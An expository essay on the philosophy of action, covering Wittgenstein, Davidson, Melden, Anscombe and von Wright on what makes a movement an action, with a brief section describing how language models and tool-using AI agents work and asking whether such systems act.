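# What Makes an Event an Action, and Whether Machines Act

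## What separates doing something from having it happen?

The philosophy of action studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to you. It usually starts from a question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it? An arm can go up without anyone raising it, as in a spasm or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, when somebody tickles a sleeper. A driver who puts an arm out of the window to signal a turn does raise it, though a film of the arm alone might look much the same.

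Wittgenstein gives no direct answer to the subtraction question, and mostly casts doubt on possible answers. One is the feeling in the muscles and joints that goes with moving. He imagines a laboratory subject with closed eyes who, under an electric current, reports that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still, so the feeling can apparently occur without the movement. Wishing is not the answer either, because someone who raises an arm does not wish for it to go up and then wait. Trying also fails, since people usually just raise an arm without trying to. He does offer a mark of voluntary movement, the absence of surprise. A man who has decided to pull a bell at five o'clock does not remark, when the clock strikes, that his arm is going up. This is a weak answer to the subtraction question, because nobody is surprised when a pounding heart slows down, and that is not an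 action.

An older answer, common in Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, is that actions are the movements caused by desires or acts of will. In *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, Robert Audi observes that the plausible answers since the 1950s have also been broadly causal. He thinks the most obvious one, that actions are movements caused by an intention, is too simple.

### Fire, ants and drivers

This question is hard partly because "doing" contrasts with more than one thing, and the contrasts are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them with examples. A fire that burns a log is active and the log is passive, because the fire causes a change that the log undergoes. Ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition that goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle sets apart what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or signalling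 a turn, as exercises of reason. Something can therefore act in the sense that a fire does without acting in the sense that a driver signalling a turn does, so people who disagree about whether it "really acts" need to say which sense they mean.

Not every tradition links the highest kind of action to reason, either. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, the Daoist classic, the ideal way of acting is neither involuntary nor directed at a goal.

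In *Three Fallacies about Action*, John Hyman thinks that philosophers use the word "act" far too narrowly. He defines acting as causing some kind of change, so the sun acts when it melts butter on a kitchen table, and soap is a cleansing agent in the plain sense of "agent". He calls the restriction of agency to human beings "absurdly provincial". His best evidence is linguistic. "Build" means the same in "Paul built a shed" as in "The wasps built a nest". Listeners assume that Paul knew what he was doing because of what they know about people, not because of what the verb means. Similarly, they would assume that the Pope had clothes on if they heard that he had walked across St Peter's Square.

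Hyman also treats active versus passive and voluntary versus not voluntary as separate distinctions. A man who unknowingly treads on an ant while crossing his garden is active, but he does not tread on it voluntarily. A child can be passive voluntarily, as when it willingly lets a parent carry it to bed.

Hyman seems right about the verbs, but his argument shows only that "causes a change" does not capture how the driver differs from the fire. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, follows the narrower practice of using "action" for anything an agent does intentionally. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in the book, set the terms of the modern dispute about reasons and causes, which concerns action in roughly that sense. An action, then, is something an agent does that is intentional under at least one description. A mere event is an occurrence that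 is nobody's action, such as an arm going up in a spasm.

Intention can take three forms. A person can intend to do something, as when a guest intends to leave tomorrow but has not yet packed. A person can act with an intention, as when a traveller turns left at a fork in order to get to Katmandu. And a person can do something intentionally, meaning on purpose and not by accident. Davidson credits these distinctions to Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) is the source of the main rival to his own theory. He at first took acting with an intention to be the basic notion and expected to explain the other two in terms of it. Years later he decided that he had been wrong, and that intending to do something, as the guest does before she has done anything, was both the basic notion and the hardest.

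The definition should leave open whether an intention is a state of mind. Most causal theorists would say it is, but Michael Thompson denies it. On his view, as described in another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who intends to do something is already under way towards doing it, even if the progress is so slight that nobody would yet say "she is doing it".

### One event under several descriptions

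A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light, and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did only one thing, which can be described in these four ways.

In Davidson's example, a man alerts a prowler by flipping a light switch. He flipped the switch intentionally, because he wanted to turn on the light, but he did not alert the prowler intentionally, because he had no idea there was one. Philosophers therefore say that an event is intentional "under a description". Davidson argues that if the man's reason applied to the event however it was described, then, since the flipping was the alerting, his reason for alerting the prowler would be that he wanted to turn on the light, which is absurd. A reason therefore explains an action only under a particular description. The agent must favour actions with some property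 and believe that this action, under that description, has it.

On Davidson's definition, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. The man did not mean to alert the prowler, but doing so was still an action, because he flipped the switch intentionally and that was the same event. Davidson concedes that ordinary speakers might hesitate to call it one. The tickled sleeper's arm movement is intentional under no description, so it is a mere event. An account of what a person did can stretch to include the consequences or shrink to the movement of a finger, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. Davidson concluded from this that people never do more than move their bodies and that "the rest is up to nature".

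Other philosophers count actions differently. Hyman, for example, denies that a person who crushes an ant by taking a step performs a single action. Either way, the man flipped the switch intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally.

### Two kinds of causal history

Every arm movement has causes, whether or not it is an action, so it matters which causes a theory is about. The immediate causal history of the driver's signal is what produced the movement on this occasion: the sight of the junction, perhaps a decision, then nerve impulses and muscle contractions. The formative history is what gave the driver the dispositions behind the signal. It includes driving lessons, learning as a child what gestures mean and, much earlier, the evolution of creatures that can learn such things.

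A movement's immediate history (what produced it this time) and its formative history (how the agent came to be disposed to make it) can vary independently. If a cramp jerks up the arm of a driver with thirty years' experience at a junction, the movement has the usual formative history of a hand signal but not the usual immediate history. A learner who read about hand signals yesterday has a different formative history, but she may raise her arm for exactly the reason an experienced driver normally does. Saying that a dog sits only because of its training describes its formative history, not what moved it to sit this time. A theory of action may require a particular immediate history, a particular formative history, both or neither.

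According to the causal theory of action, what makes a movement an action is that the agent's reasons or intentions caused it in the right way. Whether a movement is an action therefore depends on what led immediately to it. Davidson's main argument for the theory is that when an agent has several reasons to do something, a reason can be the one she acted on only if it caused her action.

The contextual account is the view that intention, rules and circumstances make a movement an action, whatever caused it. On this account, a driver's movement is a signal because he is approaching a turn, knows the rule of the road and means to follow it.

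According to the teleological account, an action is explained by its purpose, and this kind of explanation does not reduce to a causal one. Its defenders explain the driver's movement by citing the goal he was pursuing, and they do not take this to be an indirect way of citing some state that came before the movement.

Most accounts of action fall under these positions, though some philosophers hold that the agent herself, and not any state or event in her, is the cause.

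### Is an action a movement plus something?

Wittgenstein asked what remains of raising an arm once we take away the arm's going up. On a common but contested reading, the question presupposes that raising an arm consists of the arm's going up and something else, which philosophers must then identify. Critics call this the additive or decompositional picture of action.

An arm goes up whenever someone raises it, but it can also go up without anyone raising it. In *Action as a form of temporal unity*, Douglas Lavin (2016) argues that it is a plain logical mistake to conclude from these two facts that raising an arm consists of the arm going up plus some separable extra. He suggests calling this mistake the fallacy of analysis. Similarly, everything red is coloured and plenty of coloured things are not red, but it does not follow that being red consists of being coloured and meeting some further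 condition, because the only way to state that condition is as being red. Lavin suggests, more tentatively, that knowing something and believing it are related in the same way.

Anton Ford (2008), in *Action and Generality*, argues that the search for an extra feature that makes an event an action cannot succeed. The standard method takes the class of events for granted and looks for the feature that distinguishes the actions within it. This is sensible when members of the class merely happen to have the feature, as some cars happen to be parked. Action, according to Ford, is a different sort of category, because nothing a person does is an action unless she herself thinks of it as one. Any statement of the distinguishing feature must therefore eventually mention her thought about acting, which makes the explanation circular.

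Lavin takes from Anscombe the view that an action is a distinctive kind of process, rather than a movement with something added. The process unfolds in stages, and the agent's own grasp of how each stage serves the whole guides them to completion. On this view, the process is itself reason at work, rather than something that prior reasoning sets off.

Hyman also objects to the idea that some movements are actions. He argues that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, and that causing a motion cannot be the same thing as the motion. He quotes H. A. Prichard's remark that nobody would call Caesar's death, as distinct from his murder, an action. If that is right, even the common formula that an action is a movement with a special cause needs rewording, because the action would be the causing and the movement only the change caused.

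The comparison with red shows that an inference fails, but not that action resembles red. Action could still be a concept that divides into separate parts, as "bachelor" divides into being a man and never having married. Ford's circularity argument would settle more if it worked, but it depends on the premise that agents must think of what they are doing as action. Anyone who believes that cats and toddlers act, but doubts that they have that thought, will want to resist the premise.

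The failure of the additive picture, on which an action is a movement plus some further ingredient, would not refute the claim that reasons cause actions. Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, never presented his causal theory as a reduction of action to simpler parts, and he doubted that anyone could provide one. But the objections to the additive picture do threaten one way of investigating doubtful cases, which is to look inside a creature or device for the ingredient that makes its movements actions. If the picture is wrong, even a complete inventory of inner parts may not settle whether the creature or device acts.

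### The machines

The machines whose agency people now argue about are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. In prediction training, developers feed the network huge amounts of existing text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the values to make the token that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code passes its tests) scores the model's own outputs, and the algorithm makes the kind of output that earned a high reward more likely, whether or not anybody ever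 wrote anything like it. Both kinds of training belong to a model's formative history, while the immediate history of a particular answer is the computation that runs from the user's request to the tokens. Developers usually use "AI agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs commands to search the web, edit a file or send a message, ordinary software carries them out and returns the results as new text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for many steps without a person approving each one. In Hyman's broad sense, such a system is an agent when it deletes a file, just as soap is an agent when it removes grease. Whether it ever acts in the sense in which the driver does is a separate question, and developers' use of the word "agent" is not evidence either way.

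## Can intention, rules and circumstances make a movement an action?

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers thought that intention, rules and circumstances could make a movement an action. According to Kietzmann's *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (2022), the view that reasons explain actions without causing them was popular in the 1950s, but by the end of the 1970s most philosophers of action had accepted Davidson's view that reasons are causes. Some of the people Davidson argued against did not clearly hold the views he attacked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but A. I. Melden did. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) argues against the idea that some inner event turns a movement into an action, and tries to explain what does so instead.

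### Melden against acts of will

Melden rejects the idea that raising an arm begins with an act of will. On this view, the driver wills certain muscles to contract, they contract, and the arm goes up, whereas an arm that goes up in a spasm does so without an act of will. This is a neat answer to Wittgenstein's subtraction question, but Melden thinks it is incoherent, because an act of will would have to be two incompatible things. It would have to cause the muscle movement, and so be an ordinary event, like a change in a nerve. It would also have to be the willing *of* that movement, or it would not explain why the arm goes up and the leg does not.

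If the act of will is an ordinary event, Wittgenstein's question comes up again. Does the driver do the willing, or does it just occur in him? If it just occurs in him, it is hard to see how adding one mere event to another could produce an action. If he does it, the same theory requires a further act of will, and so on without end. Gilbert Ryle had posed much the same dilemma in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* extends it to intending: if intending is itself a doing, anyone who thinks every doing needs a prior intending faces the same regress.

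If the act of will is instead essentially the willing of this movement, Melden doubts that it can be a cause at all. We can tell the volition to raise an arm from the volition to raise a leg only by mentioning the arm, and he assumes that we must be able to identify a cause without mentioning its effect. (Davidson replied that one event can have several descriptions, only some of which mention its effects.) The theory also gets the order of things wrong, since most drivers could not name the muscles that lift an arm, and a driver who wanted to tense those muscles would do it by raising the arm.

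The regress is a good argument against acts of will, but it works only if the supposed cause is something the agent does. Wanting to warn the van behind is not something a driver does, any more than being thirsty is, so a theory on which wants and beliefs cause actions never starts the regress. Melden therefore has to deal with wants and motives separately, and he spends several chapters on them. He thinks a motive explains an action by telling us more about what the person is doing and what sort of person he is, which is completely different from the way a spark explains why a mixture of petrol vapour and air exploded. When we ask what the driver's motive was, we already take it for granted that he acted.

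Melden traces the search for inner events to a mistake that philosophers also make about promises. Saying some words does not seem enough to bind the speaker, so they conclude that the promise must really be a mental event behind the words. Nobody can find this event, and Melden thinks that no event could bind the speaker.

In the lecture *Wittgenstein & 'Friends' on Action and the Will*, Sandis (2015) agrees that willing is not an inner act that causes a bodily movement, but he objects to replacing talk of the will with talk about the different ways of describing actions. He thinks it was absurd to ask in the first place how my raising my arm is related to my arm's rising.

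### The driver's signal

Melden tries to answer that question, or at least one close to it. He considers just one of the many actions involved in driving a car, signalling a turn by raising an arm. Whenever the driver signals this way, he also raises his arm, an action we can describe without mentioning signals. According to Melden, the rules of the road and the proper circumstances make raising his arm a case of signalling. The rules settle what form the movement has to take, and by convention other road users treat a movement of that form, made in the right sort of place, as a signal.

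The driver's training matters as well. Melden had made this point about chess in an earlier paper, "Action" (1956). Someone who has never heard of the game can push a piece of carved wood from one square to another, but he has not made a move. A player makes a move because she has learned the game and its rules have become second nature, so she does not need to recite one before touching a piece. Similarly, an experienced driver does not consult the highway code at each junction. He follows the rule, rather than just moving in a way that happens to fit it, because he has learned the practice and is engaged in it.

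Melden does not think that the signalling is a further event, something that happens in addition to the raising of the arm. He compares it to buying food. There is a difference between placing coloured pieces of paper in somebody's palm and paying a grocer, and only an elaborate system of conventions and laws makes sense of it. But anyone standing in the shop can see the customer pay. They do not see the paper move and then infer that a payment has taken place somewhere else. H. L. A. Hart had made a similar comparison in 1949 between a piece of earth and a piece of property. Digging up a field will not turn up the ownership, which depends on accepted rules, but it is still true that the field belongs to somebody. (Hart later disowned the paper for other reasons.)

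So Melden avoids the additive picture of action. On his view, the movement of the driver's arm is an action because of the circumstances surrounding it, and it needs nothing extra inside or behind it.

But a convention can settle what others may take a movement to be without settling what the person intended to do. Melden says that, under the convention, people will understand the arm movement as a signal whatever the driver's intentions may be. Suppose a driver near a junction puts his arm out of the window to cool it, and the driver of the van behind reasonably slows down. The first driver has intentionally cooled his arm, and he has also given a signal, though not intentionally.

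### One movement, many actions

Melden's example is part of an argument he shared with two British philosophers, R. S. Peters in *The Concept of Motivation* (1958) and Peter Winch in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). A raised arm can be a signal at a junction, a vote, a bid at an auction or a greeting, and the movement might be exactly the same each time. The same action can also be done with different movements. According to Safe Routes Utah's *Rules of the Ride* (2026), a cyclist can signal a right turn either by bending the left arm upwards at the elbow or by holding the right arm straight out. Some actions need no movement at all, as in another of Melden's examples, a motorist waiting for pedestrians to cross.

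Even a complete description of a person's body movements is not enough to determine which action the person performed. Someone who had only a perfect record of every joint angle would not know whether the person was voting or greeting someone. She would also need to know where the person was, what rules applied there, and what he meant to do.

Peters compares people in society to chess players. When a parson walks towards the pulpit during a service, the congregation can predict what he will do next because they know how church services go. They don't need a theory about his nerves or muscles. The parson's training and his grasp of the conventions help explain what he does, but Peters thinks they are not causes in the sense that one movement causes another. He keeps causal explanations mainly for cases where something goes wrong, as when a man falls, twitches or forgets what he was doing.

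Peters also draws the stronger conclusion that a causal explanation of an action can never be enough. People can sign a contract with indefinitely many different movements, so he argues that no scientific law could link a type of cause to the signing of contracts.

This last step is not yet justified. The many-to-many relation between movements and actions shows that the look of a movement does not settle which action it is, but movements that look the same may have different causes. A forged banknote could match a real one down to the last fibre and still be a forgery because of where it was printed. A causal theorist can therefore accept everything said about votes and greetings, and add that a vote differs from a greeting in the intention that produced the movement.

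Winch extends the argument. He thinks behaviour has meaning because it commits the person to something. A reader who puts a slip of paper between two pages is marking her place only if she does it with the idea that the slip will show her where to start again. If she later opens the book at the slip and is baffled that anyone would start there, there is reason to doubt that she was marking her place. Likewise, a man who puts a cross on a ballot paper votes only if he lives in a society with elections and has some idea of how his cross relates to who governs. Winch concluded that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules, since we can always ask whether the person is going on in the right way.

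### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* puts much less weight on rules. She distinguishes intentional actions from everything else people do by whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them, the sense in which the answer, if there is one, gives the person's reason for acting. If a passenger asks a driver why he is raising his arm and the driver replies "I'm turning left", he accepts that the question applies.

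This definition would be useless if we could only recognise the right sense of "Why?" by already knowing which actions are intentional. Anscombe therefore works through the answers that refuse the question. One is "I wasn't aware that I was doing that." A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing but not that the plank is Smith's, so the question applies to what he is doing under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". Another is "It was involuntary", as with the jerk the body sometimes gives when a person is falling asleep. A third is that the person knew what she was doing only by observation, as when a pedestrian sees the traffic lights change and works out that she set them off by crossing. She lacks what Anscombe calls practical knowledge, the knowledge that people have of their intentional actions without observing themselves.

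Another kind of answer names a cause without giving a reason. Someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. She can say what made her do it without investigating. But the face was not her reason for knocking the cup off the table, because she had no reason.

By contrast, a person who says she raised her arm "for no particular reason" is still answering the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to somebody answering "None" when asked how much money he has in his pocket. That answer does not show that the question was out of place.

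Anscombe's most famous example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime. The poisoner has told the man this, and that better people will take over if the leaders die. The man is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. On her view, he is doing one thing under four descriptions. Each description after the first explains why he does what the previous one describes: he moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. The later descriptions are true only because of increasingly wide circumstances, such as the pipe from the pump to the cistern and the poison in the source.

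Many other things are true of the man but do not belong in this order. He is contracting certain muscles and casting a shadow on some rocks, and perhaps the pump is clicking out a rhythm. If somebody asked why he was casting that shadow, he could honestly say that he had not noticed he was. The order also comes to an end. He is pumping to put good people in power, but it would be odd to say while he pumps that he is putting them in power, since too much still has to happen.

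Anscombe also imagines a man who knows about the poison but pumps because pumping is his job and he wants his wages. She says he does not poison the inhabitants intentionally, although he knows he is poisoning them and can be very much to blame for it. She thinks it absurd that a man could choose his intention by silently telling himself that he means only to earn his pay. Facts about the case bear on whether that is all he means to do, such as whether he was pumping there every day before the poisoner arrived or came specially for this job.

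The driver's action has the same structure. He moves his arm, holds it out of the window, signals a left turn and warns the van behind. The pipe in Anscombe's example and the traffic rule in Melden's are both circumstances that make a later description true of what the person is doing. No rule turned pumping into poisoning, which is some reason to think that rules are only one kind of circumstance that can do this.

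*Elizabeth Anscombe and the Classical Will* notes that Anscombe applies the question "Why?" to very different actions, from raising an arm on impulse to the elaborate example of a man pumping water. It also argues that we must distinguish volitional actions from acts of will to explain how people know their intentional actions, so Anscombe's method has not led everyone to abandon the idea of the will.

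### Von Wright's practical inference

Kietzmann observes that, for Anscombe, practical knowledge has the same means-end structure as practical reasoning, which starts from something a person wants to achieve and ends in a step towards it. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher who had succeeded Wittgenstein as professor at Cambridge, set this structure out as an inference in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). In its simplest form it runs:

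1. A intends to bring about p.
2. A considers that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
3. Therefore A sets himself to do a.

Von Wright noticed that this is not watertight. People change their minds, forget, and run into obstacles, so he added times and let-out clauses. Applied to the driver, the improved version is roughly:

1. From now on, the driver intends the van behind to know, before the junction, that he is turning left.
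2. From now on, he considers that the van's driver will not know in time unless he raises his arm before the last lamp post.
3. Therefore, no later than when he thinks he has reached the last lamp post, he sets himself to raise his arm, unless he forgets about the time or something prevents him.

The phrase "from now on" excludes a driver who decides halfway down the road to go straight on. The word "considers" allows the belief to be false. The van's driver may live next door and already know where he is going, but the explanation of the raised arm is just as good. The conclusion refers to when he *thinks* he has reached the lamp post because he may misjudge the distance in the dark. It uses "sets himself" to raise his arm, rather than "raises" it, because the window might be stuck.

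For comparison, *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations* (Hatziioannou, 1997) describes Carl Hempel's model for explaining actions. On Hempel's model, the driver was in a certain type of situation, he was a rational agent, any rational agent in that type of situation raises an arm, and so he raised his. The premise about any rational agent is meant to be an empirical law, and Hempel thinks the explanation is incomplete without it. Von Wright uses no such law. His two premises concern only this driver, and they show what he was aiming at and why he thought raising his arm would achieve it.

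By one common definition, behaviour is an action if and only if an intention makes it a means to some end. Allwood reports this definition in *Action theory* and compares it with von Wright's view.

Von Wright tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion by imagining a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant. The man stands in front of the tyrant, aims a loaded revolver, and does nothing. He is not paralysed, and he insists afterwards that he had not changed his mind or forgotten anything. We could say that he must have given up his intention, but von Wright thinks this would be dogmatism if the only evidence for it was that he did not shoot. He concludes that the premises can be true without any behaviour following. The inference is conclusive only in retrospect, when an action has already occurred and somebody constructs the premises to make sense of it.

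This is a large concession, but it suits the contextual account well. Von Wright thinks we see the raised arm as intentional by placing it in a story about what the driver wants and believes. He does not think we could first discover an intention behind the behaviour and then use it to predict the behaviour.

The second premise is also too strong for many ordinary actions. A cyclist who knows the rules that Safe Routes Utah publishes knows that she can signal a right turn with either arm, so she does not think that she must bend her left arm. The inference explains why she signals but not why she uses her left arm, and she may have no reason for using that one. The premise could instead say that she must use one arm or the other, but then the conclusion is only that she sets herself to use one of them.

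### Are rules necessary?

Scratching an itch and going for a stroll are awkward cases for the view that actions require rules. A person can easily signal wrongly, but it is hard to say what strolling wrongly would be. Alasdair MacIntyre made this objection to Winch in 1967, using the examples of going for a walk and smoking a cigarette. Winch's test for the presence of a rule was whether it makes sense to speak of a mistake, and it is hard to find one here unless the person has some further purpose, such as getting to the post office. In the preface to the second edition of his book, in 1990, Winch admitted that he had been careless in saying that all meaningful behaviour is rule-governed, and that distinguishing several kinds of rule was not enough to correct this.

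Readers disagree about whether Melden made the same mistake. In his introduction to a 1970 anthology on action, Myles Brand took him to hold that a person performs an action only if she obeys the appropriate rules, and called this the rule-following account. Jerome Shaffer had used the looser label "contextual", and other readers agree that Melden's theory is more flexible than Brand thought.

*Free Action* supports the looser reading. Melden says that somebody could have the concept of a human action without having the concept of traffic rules. He allows that a person may raise an arm merely to stretch his muscles, and that sometimes the right answer to "Why?" is "No reason at all". Rules matter much more to signalling than to stretching because signalling depends on convention.

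Melden does make a weaker claim that still gives social life a central place. He thinks that to understand the concept of a human action, we have to understand that people's actions *can* have social and moral descriptions, even though many do not. A person who stretches is the same sort of being as one who pays a bill, breaks a promise or lets a pedestrian cross. This seems plausible as a claim about our concept of a person, but it is less convincing about action in general, since a toddler who reaches for a biscuit seems to act before she is party to any network of moral considerations. Melden could reply that he is only discussing human conduct and that the toddler is on her way into it, but he would then have to explain what she is doing until she gets there.

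Scratching is a harder case than strolling because it may not be intentional. Someone who scratches her ear while reading may not know that she is doing it. If a friend asks why, she says "Was I?", which rejects the question and so, by Anscombe's test, means the scratching was not intentional. But it was not a spasm either, and she could have stopped at once. Brian O'Shaughnessy later called such movements sub-intentional acts; his examples include the idle movements of a tongue in a mouth. The requirement that an action be intentional under some description excludes these acts, even without the demand for rules.

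### Which action, or whether any?

Suppose now that the driver is thirty metres from his turn. He knows the rule, intends to signal and is just about to do so when a cramp jerks his arm into exactly the right position. The road, the rules, his training and even his intention are as they should be, and the van behind slows down. But he did not raise his arm. We could use the context to identify which action this was if it were an action, but the context does not seem to establish that it was one.

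A defender of the contextual account can say that the cramp is one of the circumstances. Nobody who knew about it would say that the driver had signalled intentionally, and if his passenger asked why he raised his arm, he would answer that he didn't, it was a cramp. His answer is right, but the natural explanation is that the cramp moved his arm and his intention did not, which is what a causal theorist would say. Von Wright's inference has a similar difficulty. Both of its premises are true of the driver with cramp, and his arm goes up on time. But he did not *set himself* to raise it, and "set himself" already describes a person as doing something.

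The driver with cramp would probably not trouble Melden, because he never defined an action as a movement in certain surroundings, so the case is not a counterexample to any definition of his. He says that an account of action has to start with an agent who does things for reasons. He considers the objection that this makes "agent" and "action" indefinable, and so leaves them as mysterious as acts of will. He replies that we explain a concept by tracing its connections with others, such as intention, desire, belief, reason and decision, rather than by breaking it into parts.

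That position is consistent, but it helps only people who already know that they are dealing with an agent. Allwood distinguishes defining action from giving criteria for applying action words, and much of the contextual account reads best as an answer to the second problem. Once we know that the driver did something, we can tell from his surroundings that "signalled a turn" is the right phrase for it.

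Alvin Goldman, a causal theorist, adopts this part of the account while keeping his own. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), he says that when a driver extends his arm out of the car window, this "conventionally generates" his signalling for a turn, meaning that a rule makes the first count as the second in those circumstances. Goldman treats them as two actions, where Anscombe would see one action under two descriptions, but both can agree that the rule explains why extending the arm counts as signalling. The rule does not explain what makes the arm's movement a case of someone extending it. Goldman thinks that this requires wants and beliefs that cause the movement.

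Many older cars had a small illuminated arm that swung out of the bodywork when the driver worked a switch. Under the rules of the road, its movement at a junction was a signal, just as a driver's raised arm was. The driver acted, because he worked the switch intending to signal, but nobody thinks the illuminated arm did. The contextual account can accommodate this, since it includes intention as well as rules and circumstances. But the driver with cramp also meant to signal, so merely having the intention at the time is not enough. Davidson pressed Melden on what ties an intention to a particular movement.

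## Must a reason be a cause to explain an action?

Davidson thought that Melden's account of the driver never explains why he raised his arm. Davidson grants that a driver who knows the rule and raises his arm at a turn has signalled. But suppose that, just before signalling, the driver sees a friend on the pavement and raises his arm to wave. Everything in Melden's story is still true. The driver has a reason to raise his arm, because he ought to be signalling, but that is not why he raises it.

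Melden could add that the driver raised his arm in order to signal. This would explain the movement, but only because "in order to signal" already means that he acted for that reason, and the question was what acting for a reason is. Davidson agrees that learning somebody's reason gives us a new description of what he did, one that fits it into a setting of rules, practices and expectations. But he doubts that appealing to settings and patterns answers the question. A cause and its effect, such as a spark and the fire it starts, also form a pattern, and we understand that pattern as well as any. Anyone who thinks reasons and actions form a different kind of pattern has to say what it is.

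### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's own account starts from what he calls a primary reason, which is a pro attitude (such as a desire) paired with a belief. He sets two conditions:

- **C1:** A primary reason why someone did A, under the description d, must consist of a pro attitude that she has towards actions with some property and her belief that A, under the description d, has this property.
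- **C2:** "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

Pro attitudes include moral views, tastes and passing whims as well as desires, and a person can have one without thinking the action a good idea. Davidson imagines a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but who, even as he gives in, does not believe it is worth doing. So C1 requires only that the agent saw something in the action. The waving driver's wish to warn the van, together with his belief that raising his arm would do it, satisfies C1 even though he raised his arm for a different reason. C2 excludes such cases. Davidson did not think that C1 and C2 together define acting for a reason, since a desire can also cause the action it favours through an abnormal chain of events.

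Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, describes a woman, Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve. She wants to do both and knows that the trip would let her do either, so both reasons satisfy C1. But she goes only to meet Carol. The journey might look the same whichever reason she acted on, so what makes it true that she went to meet Carol and not Steve? Davidson would answer that her wish to meet Carol caused her to go and her wish to meet Steve did not. Davidson's challenge to anyone who rejects this answer is to supply another.

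The challenge is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson says that the causal account wins "failing a satisfactory alternative", so one good alternative would remove most of its support. The challenge also assumes that there is a fact about which reason Amelie acted on. Davidson's example of two motives makes this plausible. Somebody who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner would prefer to have acted on the kinder motive, and can be wrong about which one made him do it.

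### The logical connection argument

Many of Davidson's opponents thought that C2 could not possibly be true. Their best-known reason for thinking so, which he found in Melden, Winch, Peters and others, was the logical connection argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. A cause and its effect must be logically independent, so that we can only learn from experience that one produces the other.
2. Wanting to signal and signalling are not logically independent. We cannot say what the want is without mentioning signalling. And if a driver knew how to signal, had nothing to stop him and no reason not to, and still did not signal, we would doubt that he wanted to.
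3. Therefore wanting to signal does not cause signalling.

Davidson replies that causal links hold between events, while logical links hold between descriptions of them. For example, calling a woman's burn "sunburn" already implies that the sun caused it, because an identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn. It is therefore true by definition that the sun caused her sunburn, but the sun still caused it. If we describe the same burn as "the red patch on her shoulder", a doctor could discover that the sun caused it. Davidson makes the general point that if A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is a causal truth, though a trivial one because of how we picked out the events.

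He also thinks the logical link is weaker than the argument needs. The man in his earlier example flipped a switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but no rule of logic connects that desire with flipping a switch. Wanting to turn on the light is more closely linked to turning it on, but the link is little more than one phrase containing the other. People often want to turn on a light and fail, or turn one on by accident.

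A defender of the argument might say that wanting something is just being disposed to do whatever one believes will achieve it. Then a want would explain an action much as solubility explains why a sugar lump dissolved in tea. Davidson thinks that even this would be a causal explanation, though not an interesting one. But he denies that wants are such simple dispositions, because they also show in feelings and in actions other than the one being explained. For example, a driver who wants to signal may swear when he finds that the window is stuck.

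This reply seems decisive against the numbered argument above, and against any version that draws conclusions about causes directly from the words we use. Von Wright had a more careful version. As Kietzmann explains it, if we say that the driver intended to warn the van and thought he had to raise his arm to do so, we must describe his arm's movement as his carrying out that intention, or contradict ourselves. But this too is a constraint on how we describe him, and Davidson can accept it.

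Melden had another objection, which is harder to dismiss. Wants and beliefs are states that a person may be in for years, whereas a cause, strictly speaking, is an event, so a causal explanation needs an event that made the driver's arm go up. Davidson answers that at some moment the driver noticed his turn coming up, and that philosophers had missed such events because they were looking for a special inner experience, like a pang or an act of will. Melden also demanded an event that occurs in all cases of raising an arm and only in those cases, and Davidson admits that he cannot produce one. But nobody can name such an event for all collapsing bridges either, and their collapses still have causes.

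### Causes without psychological laws

According to Hume, one event causes another only if events like the first are always followed by events like the second. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré used this account to argue against the view that reasons are causes. They thought that an ordinary causal claim implies that the same thing would happen again in the same circumstances, whereas saying that a man did something because somebody threatened him does not imply that he would do it again.

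Many causal theorists answer that we have rough laws about reasons and actions and could gradually improve them. Davidson thinks this is a delusion. The consideration that looks afterwards like *the* reason for an action was usually one of several at the time. A law that could predict the action would have to specify the relative strength of all the agent's desires and beliefs, and we will not get one by refining a rule of thumb about what threatened people do.

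Davidson argues instead that causal claims do not need laws of this kind. Someone who sees a rock hit a window can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He also imagines a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. If the hurricane caused the catastrophe, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but it would be absurd to look for a law relating events by the pages they appear on. He thinks it only slightly less absurd to look for a law relating hurricanes and catastrophes. The laws needed to predict the damage exactly would use different concepts.

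Hume's principle has two readings. It might mean that a causal claim implies a law stated in the same terms as the claim, or only that some law covers the two events under some description, perhaps one nobody has thought of. Davidson accepts the weaker reading and suggests that the laws behind our actions may be neurological, chemical or physical.

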